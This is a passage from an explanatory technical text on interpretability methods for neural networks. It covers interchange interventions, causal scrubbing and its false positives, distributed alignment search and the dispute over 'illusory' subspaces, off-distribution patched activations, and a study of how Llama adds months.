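3. Swap activations between many pairs of inputs, in both directions. Connect two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether an input belongs to the group, and test it on new inputs.

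The last step is needed because even a poor hypothesis will succeed on some inputs by chance. If a classifier can predict which new inputs belong to the group, the group's boundary is probably not due to chance.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate a logical formula:

answer = (p and q) or r

Here p and q are each true when two particular symbols in the input differ, and r is true when two others match. Each is true half the time. The model reached 99.7% accuracy, but it could have been using an equivalent formula, (p or r) and (q or r).

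Li and colleagues deliberately started with an overly simple hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. They searched for directions that might carry this variable and found a place in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. When they grouped the inputs, "p and q" was false for every input in one group and true for every input in the other. Swaps usually succeeded within a group but often failed between groups.

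A short calculation shows why. Suppose the place carries only r. After a swap, the network combines the base's value of "p and q" with the source's value of r, whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's whole answer. These differ only if r is false in the source and "p and q" differs between the two inputs. If p, q and r are independent, the probability of this is

½ × (2 × ¼ × ¾) = 3/16

The IIA would then be 100% within each group and 50% between the groups, or 13/16 (81%) overall, which is close to the measured 0.78. So that score came mostly from a hypothesis that wrongly equated one part of the formula with the whole.

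Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the hypothesis as a separate variable. They found one place that carried it almost perfectly and an earlier place that carried it only partly. Grouping the inputs again at the earlier place separated out p. Together the two rounds recovered the formula (p and q) or r. The network's having a place for "p and q" is evidence against the equivalent formula, which never computes that quantity.

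High scores within a group still need checking. In the group where "p and q" is true, the answer is always true, so every swap succeeds whatever information the location carries. The other group contains both answers, so it is a real test. If later layers did not use the location, the method would find two perfect groups, one for each answer, because swaps between inputs with the same answer would never change the answer.

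The same concern applies to an experiment in which Li and colleagues looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that carried a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. The IIA was only 14.3%. Grouping the inputs revealed clusters of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities within which the IIA was around 98%. But swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the language unchanged, so a swap that had no effect would also score well. The clusters show that the hypothesis fails on swaps between languages, but their high scores are not evidence that the chosen part of the activations carries language.

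Their third experiment is more convincing. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, but almost all the well-explained inputs asked about one of the first three statements or the last one. An earlier study that checked each position separately had found the same weakness in the middle of the list. New inputs selected by a simple rule based on position had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by a classifier that used the model's activations had an IIA of 98%. Since these inputs cover several positions, many of the swaps should change the answer, and swaps at a location with no effect on the output would fail that test.

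The logic task was unusually favourable because the researchers already knew which quantities might distinguish the groups. In ordinary text, someone has to notice what the inputs in a group have in common. Li and colleagues also warn that their experiments mostly involve one variable at a time, and that large, well-explained groups may be harder to find when several variables interact.

### How causal scrubbing works

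Most interchange tests change one variable and check that the answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing makes many swaps at once, all of which should leave the network's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed it at Redwood Research so that researchers would not have to design new tests for each hypothesis, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

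The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a diagram of variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. Any part without a variable counts as unimportant. The procedure then works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a random reference input.
2. Look at each part that feeds into the output. If it is supposed to carry a variable, pick a random input on which that variable has the same value as on the reference input.
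3. Use the new input as the reference for that part, and repeat the second step for whatever feeds into it, until reaching the network's input.
4. Take the activations of unimportant parts from random inputs.
5. Compute the output from all these activations and compare it with the correct answer for the original reference input.
6. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are.

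One hypothesis is that an equality network computes both equalities and then compares them. For the reference input (a,a,b,c), the answer is false. The part for the left equality can use any input whose left pair matches, such as (d,d,e,e). The part for the right equality can use any input whose right pair doesn't match, such as (f,g,h,a).

The procedure then continues one step further back. Under the hypothesis, the part for the left equality depends only on x1 and x2, which are now both d. It can therefore receive its first symbol from (d,a,c,c) and its second from (b,d,a,f), while whatever it receives from the right pair comes from another random input. The network is now working with pieces of at least five inputs. If the hypothesis is right, it should still output "false". If the part for the left equality carried x1 instead, its activation would now carry d rather than a, and the output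 would probably be wrong.

Chan and colleagues report the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

recovered = 100 × (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

The random loss is the network's loss when its outputs are compared with shuffled labels. A hypothesis that preserves none of the relevant information recovers about 0%, and a perfect one recovers 100%.

Chan and colleagues used this score to improve an explanation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, these heads relied on an earlier head that usually attends to the previous token. One version of the explanation recovered 86% of the loss. The earlier head behaves differently around quotation marks and a few common words, and adding a crude rule for those cases raised the score to 89%. They knew the rule was partly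 wrong, so the improvement shows only that it captured something useful.

Interchange tests and causal scrubbing replace activations with ones from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because an unusual activation may trigger a different mechanism. Suppose a network trained with dropout has a spare component that takes over when the main one outputs zero. Setting the main component to zero would activate the spare, so the main one would appear unimportant. An activation from another input would be within the normal range, so it would not activate the spare, but it would carry the wrong information and performance would fall.

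*Causal Abstraction* points out that causal scrubbing uses the hypothesised algorithm only to choose inputs. The method never changes a variable in the algorithm and compares the result with the network's. It tests whether certain differences between inputs matter, and its score depends only on how well the scrubbed network performs.

### False hypotheses with perfect scores

Causal scrubbing relies on average performance, so it can let a false hypothesis pass. Suppose the task is to output 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1 (XOR), but the network returns the first bit. A researcher believes that it returns the second bit, so causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first with a random one. If the input bits are uniformly random, the network is correct half the time both before and after the replacement, and the test doesn't reject the hypothesis.

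| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after the swaps, although the hypothesis names the wrong bit. The network does no better than chance to begin with, so the swaps have no performance to destroy. The percentage of loss recovered is undefined because the random loss is also 0.5, which makes the formula divide by zero.

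The problem can also occur in a network that performs much better than chance. Let the input be three digits followed by either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The correct answer is the sum of all four numbers, but the network always adds 2 too many, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the network ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number with a random one:

- In half of all cases, the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2.
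- In a quarter of cases, −1 replaces 1. This lowers the output by 2 and cancels the network's mistake, so the error is 0.
- In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4.

The average error is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2. With shuffled labels, the average error is about 6, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though it leaves out a number the network uses every time.

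Looking at each example separately exposes both mistakes. In the XOR task, errors of 0 and 1 all become averages of 0.5, and in the sum task, a constant error of 2 becomes a mixture of 0, 2 and 4. Squaring the errors before averaging would also expose the mistake in the sum task, since the average would rise from 4 to 6.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless prefer average loss because some of a network's behaviour is noise. A test that required each output to stay the same would reject a hypothesis that explained all the useful behaviour but not the noise. Comparing per-example losses is therefore a good check for false positives, but a mismatch does not always mean that the hypothesis leaves out anything important. Cancellation is more likely when a network makes many errors, because random swaps then have more chances to correct one.

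Some of the false positives that Chan and colleagues themselves describe also depend on cancellation. For instance, an induction head might add 10 to the right answer's logit while one component subtracts 3 and another adds 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head would seem to explain the whole result.

In another of their examples, the hypothesis includes information that the network lacks. The task is to guess a bit that the network cannot work out. On easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The network sensibly guesses on easy rounds and answers "I don't know" on hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

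Someone might instead hypothesize, falsely, that the network gives the correct answer on hard rounds. For a hard round whose correct answer is 1, scrubbing can then substitute any input on which the network is supposed to answer 1. Half of these are easy rounds on which it happened to guess 1. The scrubbed network therefore gives the correct answer on half of all hard rounds, and its average score rises to 2.625. A score so far above the original is suspicious, but a smaller effect of the same kind could hide the harm done by leaving out a component the network needs.

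To catch such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest letting a critic add details to a hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis had left out something important. They believe this would expose all the false positives they describe. But in the sum task, adding the missing last number to the hypothesis leaves the average error at 2, so the critic could not detect the omission from the score. Choosing the most harmful permitted swap would work better there, because always replacing the last number with 1 raises the average error to 3.

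### Large nodes and the cost of small ones

Causal scrubbing also does not test how a network computes a variable inside a single node of the hypothesis. Suppose a network checks whether 1/x1 is less than 1/x2, and the hypothesis has one node for whether x1 is greater than x2. For whole numbers from 1 to 9, the two comparisons always give the same answer, so the hypothesis passes. If x1 is −1 and x2 is 1, they disagree, and a researcher who took the hypothesis literally would predict the wrong answer.

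Because of this limitation, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish a network that sorts a list by quicksort from one that uses mergesort, a different sorting method, if the hypothesis has a single node for sorting. Such a hypothesis doesn't really specify a method. If the researcher divides quicksort into steps and says which part of the network performs each one, a network that uses mergesort should fail the test. Critics have described the limitation too broadly, saying that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish the two methods without mentioning that this depends on the hypothesis.

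For example, suppose a network adds x1 and x2 first, then x3, but a researcher thinks the first step computes x2 + x3. If the researcher is right, replacing that step's activation on the input (4,9,6) with its activation on (1,7,8) should leave the output unchanged, since x2 + x3 is 15 in both. But the activation holds x1 + x2, so the swap changes it from 13 to 8, and the network outputs 14 instead of 19. A hypothesis with one node for the whole sum would have passed this kind of test.

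Smaller nodes make the test more specific, but they can require much more computation. Causal scrubbing needs a separate copy of the input for every path through the hypothesis's diagram. In a transformer, information can pass through each attention or MLP layer or skip it by staying in the residual stream, so each layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 24 such layers and therefore 2²⁴ paths, or almost 17 million. If a hypothesis gave every layer a role and connected it to all the earlier ones, computing a single scrubbed output would require randomly choosing an input for each of these paths.

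Most hypotheses need far less computation to test, because unimportant parts can take their activations from ordinary runs. Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, and reduced it to a diagram with five computations. But one node then had to represent everything an attention head's output depended on, including computation in earlier layers. Researchers can usually run a full test only by treating large parts of the network as single nodes, and the test doesn't examine what happens inside those nodes.

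### Circuits that fall short of the full standard

Even simple circuits may not pass these tests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. One circuit, which chooses whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

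Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. The first of the two conditions they divide it into is that activations with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable. To test this, they restricted each node to two values, one for "on" and one for "off", and found that the circuits still performed well on some tasks but not on others.

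A circuit can fail this check and still be understandable. In a circuit that tracks brackets, one node has three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Reducing these to two loses information that the model needs, so the assumption that the node is either on or off is wrong.

The second condition is that replacing an unimportant node's activation with its activation on any training text should not affect the result. Gao and colleagues used a weaker test, fixing each node outside the circuit at its average activation, because early experiments had shown that the full condition was much harder to meet. They argue that an unnatural average should harm a circuit more often than it helps. They also deleted the circuits from the models, which severely damaged performance on the tasks. This is good evidence that the circuits matter, but testing with activations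 from random training texts could still show that a circuit depends on nodes outside it.

The explanations nevertheless led to correct predictions about new inputs. In the bracket circuit, an attention head averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would then mistake a nested list for a flat one and close it with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

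## Searching for the subspace that carries a variable

Activation patching and interchange tests usually swap a component's whole activation, but few components carry only one variable. In GPT-2 small, for example, the S-inhibition heads carry both the repeated name and the place of its first mention, so swapping a head's output changes both. Variables usually share neurons within a component too. The next layer starts by multiplying the activation by its weights, so it can read a variable from a mixture of neurons as easily as from one, and training puts little pressure on the network to keep variables in separate neurons. The two-neuron network described earlier stored its inputs along rotated axes. Researchers therefore look for a subspace, a set of directions in activation space, that carries the variable, and swap only the part of the activation that lies in it.

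### Patching along a direction

Let v be a direction, written as a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The product v · h measures how far an activation h extends along v. To patch along v, a researcher gives the base activation the source's value of this product and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

If later layers of the hand-built equality network add h1 and h2, a single direction, (1/√2, 1/√2), carries the left equality. When the base is (1,0), a mismatch, and the source is (0,0), a match, patching along this direction gives (½,−½). Its entries add up to 0, which means "match". Swapping the base and source gives (½,½), which adds up to 1 and means "no match". Both answers are right, although the network never produces either activation in an ordinary run.

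For a subspace with several directions, the formula becomes

h′ = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where the columns of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another.

An activation with hundreds of entries has far too many possible directions to try one by one. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023, which learns the directions:

1. Choose a place in the network, a variable in the hypothesised algorithm and a number of directions.
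2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the answer c that each swap should produce.
3. Swap activations along some initial directions and compute the loss, −log p(c), averaged over the pairs. The loss is low if the patched network gives the predicted answers a high probability.
4. Adjust the directions in small steps that lower the loss, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
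5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

A trained probe's direction only has to correlate with the variable, while the direction that DAS finds has to change the network's answers as the hypothesis predicts. On the equality network, Geiger and colleagues found directions for both equalities that passed this test perfectly, although no way of dividing up the individual neurons did.

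DAS searches one place at a time, so a researcher who doesn't know where to look has to repeat it for many layers and token positions. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (*PLOT*, 2026) shortlist the places first. They record how swapping each of the algorithm's variables changes the answer over many input pairs, do the same at each candidate place in the network, and match the two sets of effects. Running DAS only at the best matches was about as accurate as running it everywhere. It was 3.6 times faster on a network that adds binary numbers and about 20 times faster on multiple-choice questions for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Chang and colleagues warn that a high IIA supports a match only on the pairs tested and does not establish that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

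### A signal through a dormant neuron

DAS optimises the network's answers, so it can find a direction that produces the right answers in a way the network never uses by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x

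The first neuron varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so it is dormant. The third carries x to the output.

With x′ = 3 as the source and x = 1 as the base, we can patch along the sum of the first two directions, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source activation (3,0,3) has component 3/√2 along v, and the base activation (1,0,1) has component 1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1,1,0) to the base activation, giving (2,1,1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, the same as if the patch had replaced x with x′.

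| What the patch replaces | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1,0,1) | 1 |
| The first neuron | (3,0,1) | 1 |
| The second neuron | (1,0,1) | 1 |
| Both of these neurons | (3,0,1) | 1 |
| Only the part along their sum | (2,1,1) | 3 |
| The third neuron | (1,0,3) | 3 |

The first neuron differs between the two inputs, and the second affects the output. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the first neuron to change the second, while the third neuron keeps its base value of 1. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100%. But replacing both neurons completely has no effect, because the second neuron, which is dormant, then stays at zero.

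### The same pattern in GPT-2

This effect can easily arise in the MLP layers of transformers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a weight matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers added to the residual stream. At least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons therefore have no effect on the layer's output. Activations along some of these directions tend to correlate with a variable in the residual stream, because the MLP takes the stream as its input. Changing the activations along other directions can move the output in any direction in the residual stream, including one that later attention heads use. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in nearly any MLP layer between two communicating components, even if that layer has no part in the task.

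They tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), where the S-inhibition heads signal the place of the repeated name to the name movers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the fractional fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names:

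fall = 1 − LD patched / LD base

A fall of 100% leaves no preference between the names, and a larger fall reverses the preference. A negative value means the patch strengthened the preference for the right name.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Share of answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
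| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP results resemble those from the toy network. One direction has a large effect, while the whole layer has a small opposite effect. Removing the part of the direction that later layers cannot detect also removes most of the effect. Overfitting to the training examples does not explain the result, since the test used new names, objects and sentence patterns. Using only one direction does not explain the problem either, since a subspace of 100 directions gave a fall of 62%.

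Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, fed by the same residual stream, and added the change in its output to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even stronger effect than the original. This is good evidence that such a direction can exist simply because of where an MLP sits in the network, regardless of what the layer has learned.

The direction in the residual stream is more convincing. Everything that earlier layers write at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there, whereas signals can bypass the MLP. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without using DAS, which direction would most strongly shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The result was close to the learned direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. Identical directions would score 1, and random ones typically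 about 0.03. After removing the part of the learned direction that could not affect where the name movers attend, patching still produced a fall of 127.5%.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Dormant directions may also explain a puzzling result about editing facts in language models. The 2022 study that used noise to locate facts in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers also introduced ROME, which edits a fact by changing the output weights of one MLP layer. For instance, ROME can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits could succeed in layers where the fact did not seem to be located. This is puzzling because edits should work best in the layers where a fact is located, if that is where the model stores it.

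ROME replaces the layer's output matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers. For a hidden activation h, this adds (b · h)a to the layer's output. Patching along a direction v has a similar effect on the output:

change from the patch = (v · h_source − v · h_base) Wv

Both interventions compute one number from the hidden activation, multiply a fixed vector by it, and add the result to the residual stream. Multiplying by W removes the disconnected part of v from that vector, so this part affects only the number. It can therefore detect whatever distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from other subjects, while the rest of v produces the new answer.

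Makelov and colleagues constructed a matching one-direction intervention for each ROME edit. To do this, they generalised ordinary patching slightly, letting v have any length and subtracting (v · h)v instead of using a source activation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two interventions had similar effects on the new answer's probability and disturbed the layer's output by similar amounts. Without the disconnected part of v, the intervention almost stopped working, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. They also derived a weight edit from each one-direction patch and found that the model's predictions differed little between the two.

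A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can write a new answer to the residual stream, but it is poor evidence that the layer stored the old one. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the fact. But the comparison did not check whether related facts changed consistently, as they would if the edit had changed the model's underlying knowledge.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

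Makelov and colleagues called these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who included the developers of DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). On their reading of the definition, a direction is illusory if patching along it has the intended effect, but the effect is much smaller when the direction's disconnected part is removed. They apply this test to the toy network's third neuron, which both sides regard as a sound explanation.

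The output weights are (0,2,1), so the output ignores any change at right angles to that vector. One such change is (0,−1,2), because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The third neuron's direction, (0,0,1), therefore has a disconnected part too:

(0,0,1) = (0,−0.4,0.8) + (0,0.4,0.2)

The first part on the right has no effect on the output. If we patch from 3 into 1 along the second part alone, using the formula above without rescaling that part to length 1, the output is 1.4 instead of 3. The sound direction therefore loses 80% of its effect and counts as an illusion.

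This figure depends on the decision not to rescale the remaining part of the direction, which Makelov and colleagues do rescale in their experiments. Rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the loss even larger. The rescaled direction is (0,2,1)/√5, and patching along it gives the activation (1,0.8,1.4) and an output of 3. But removing the disconnected part from the supposedly illusory direction leaves the same rescaled direction, so the illusory direction also passes the test. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the sound one only 20%. The test therefore can't identify the sound direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

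Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a network's activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, and that training does not prevent a useful variable from correlating with this variation. A direction that does carry the variable may therefore have a large disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that the pattern in MLP layers is probably common, but regard it as a fact about how networks encode information.

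Makelov and colleagues themselves concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. If we use (1,1,0)/√2 and (−1,1,0)/√2 as the first two axes and keep the third, the network's calculation becomes

y = x − x + x

Each term now comes from one axis. Patching the first axis from 3 into 1 gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, so the supposedly illusory direction looks like an ordinary copy of the input whose effect another copy usually cancels. Makelov and colleagues show that if the other two axes are chosen differently, the "illusory" direction plays the role of the third neuron, while the other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either description.

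They respond that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the output of attention heads in the residual stream. Other research suggests that heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work, so they see good reason to keep the two separate. They also doubt that so many MLP layers would contain strong signals that almost exactly cancel. The result with random weights supports this view, since the random layer could not have learned such a pair of signals. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the MLP direction, but they rely on assumptions about which parts of a network are natural units.

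Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they had previously obtained an IIA of about 85% for a reasoning task in another model, Alpaca. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find the variable, which would mean that DAS had not produced a misleading result. They also object to the logit-difference measure. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's behaviour hardly changes.

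That example doesn't match the GPT-2 results well, because GPT-2's logit difference in the test was about 3.3. A fall of 46.7% reduces the odds on the right name from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large drop for one component, since four heads write the place signal and three do most of the reading. A researcher who relied on IIA would have rejected the direction, but one who looked for partial effects might well have included the MLP in the circuit.

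The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction can easily overfit. The hypothesis is also uninteresting, since it is only that the patched model should return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. Their objection applies to the learned patches for facts, but not to the IOI experiment, which used separate test data, or to the algebra that connects patches with edits.

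When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search with IIA, they got similar results, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. DAS scored about 48% on layer 8's combined attention output, but 0% on each of the layer's heads separately and less than 20% on the two most important heads together. The variable is therefore spread over several heads, and searching each one alone would miss it. Both groups' results favour searching the residual stream, though a direction found there still needs evidence about which components write to it and read from it.

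### Activations the network never produces

The toy patch set to 1 a neuron that is always 0 in ordinary runs. Swapping part of an activation can easily produce one that never occurs in ordinary runs, even if both the base and the source activations are natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred at (0,0). Taking the first coordinate from (r,0) and the second from (0,r) gives (r,r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that some swap will land outside the region of natural activations unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the patched axes.

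They also found that three methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and using a version of DAS that learns the size of the subspace. This shift alone does not invalidate the methods' results.

Such a change is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the calculations in later layers. For example, suppose one number in an activation is 2 for small inputs and 5 for large ones, but later calculations depend only on whether it is positive. Swapping 5 for 2 may create a combination of activation values that never occurs naturally, but it doesn't alter any later calculation. If multiplying the activation by the next layer's weights cancels the change, it cannot affect a claim about that layer's output, but it could affect a claim about how individual neurons contribute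 to the output.

A change is misleading if it produces the expected answer through a route that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs to a layer of three neurons:

n1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

n2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

n3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers "A" if n1 + n2 + n3 is positive and "B" otherwise. There are two natural activations for each class. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (½,½,0,−½), and the experiment adds this difference to each class B activation:

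| Activation | n1 | n2 | n3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1,0,1,0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0,1,1,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0,0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (½,½,1,−½) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (½,½,1,½) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first succeeds only because of n3, which is zero for every natural activation. A researcher who looked only at the answers would not notice this, and the added direction would seem to carry the difference between the classes.

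The effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, which depends on n3 and on a number from the context. In ordinary runs, the network answers C only if that number exceeds 1.25. After the first edit, anything above 0.75 is enough. Testing the edit only with values below 0.75 would not reveal this change. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their normal range and testing it in several contexts.

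Their proposed fix is to make DAS prefer patched activations that resemble natural ones. For each swap, the researcher finds ordinary inputs for which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap should produce. The average of their activations is the target t. The counterfactual latent loss measures how far the patched activation h′ is from it:

L_CL = ½‖h′ − t‖² − ½cos(h′, t)

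The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. DAS minimises its usual loss plus ε × L_CL, where ε sets the weight given to similarity.

On the reasoning task in Alpaca, small values of ε brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues also tested a version of the loss that compares only the subspaces assigned to the algorithm's variables. In an artificial task with ten classes, using this loss alone reduced the distance between the natural and patched distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of the training data.

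However, a smaller disturbance can still activate a hidden route, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying the harmful cases. A loss that pulls patches towards an average of natural activations could also make a true hypothesis fail, because the average need not itself be natural. In Grant and colleagues' three-neuron example, the average of the two natural class A activations is (½,½,1,0). All three neurons are zero there, so the network outputs "B".

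### Addition in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) combines DAS with several checks that address these problems. The study tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, so the model might answer by moving six steps around that circle. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

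The model's errors suggest that it was adding rather than moving around a circle. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% accurate when the answer passed December. Moving around a circle should be equally easy in both cases.

Feucht and colleagues then used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer in the residual stream at the last token. They ran similar searches for weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=". Each subspace had at most 16 directions out of 4,096, and they tested it on 512 pairs of prompts that they had kept out of training. The table gives the best results around the MLP in layer 18:

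| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points right after the MLP, which suggests that this layer combines the two inputs. The lower scores for plain addition mean that DAS did not cleanly separate the two numbers being added.

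These results don't show whether the answer subspace contains 14 or February, because copying it into another question about months should produce "February" either way. Feucht and colleagues therefore copied activations between tasks, using the subspaces for both. When they patched from a question about months into a plain sum, the model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. It never answered with a month. The patches also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. Even on questions about months that the model had answered wrongly, patching revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February". These tests are much better evidence for addition than the IIA scores, because the two hypotheses predict different answers in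 them.

The researchers next looked at how the model encodes the sum n. They trained linear probes on plain addition to predict

sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T)

for various periods T. Together, the two values describe a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A period of 10 tracks the last digit, for example, and a period of 2 tracks whether the sum is odd or even. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 arithmetic. For months, a circle that supported the calendar explanation would need a period of 12, but probes for the answer's position on the calendar circle did not work reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

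Feucht and colleagues used the probes trained on plain addition to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. On average, the model's answers moved to the intended values. Since the probes had not been trained on those tasks, this is evidence that the tasks share an encoding. But the edits had to be ten times as large as the natural signal, and they failed on some individual prompts. Edits of that size may well have pushed activations outside their normal range, so this is weaker evidence than the patches between tasks.

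The last check was on the MLP itself, where only 28 neurons, about 0.2%, wrote strongly to the subspace for the answer to plain addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero left accuracy at 86%. In GPT-2's IOI task, by contrast, the MLP with the suspicious direction made little difference as a whole. The 28 neurons also fall into groups that write to circles with different periods. When the researchers removed just the two neurons that track odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as expected from the neurons' proposed role.

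The account is least complete for weekdays. With Monday counted as 1, sums copied from weekday questions into plain addition came out 4 too high. Feucht and colleagues adjusted their numbering to fit this, but got the most consistent results in the probe experiment by counting Saturday as 0. They have no good explanation for either choice. Removing the 28 neurons also harms the model's answers about weekdays, so the model probably uses the same addition mechanism there. Nobody has worked out which number it assigns to each day.

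## Flexible alignment maps and explanations that are not unique

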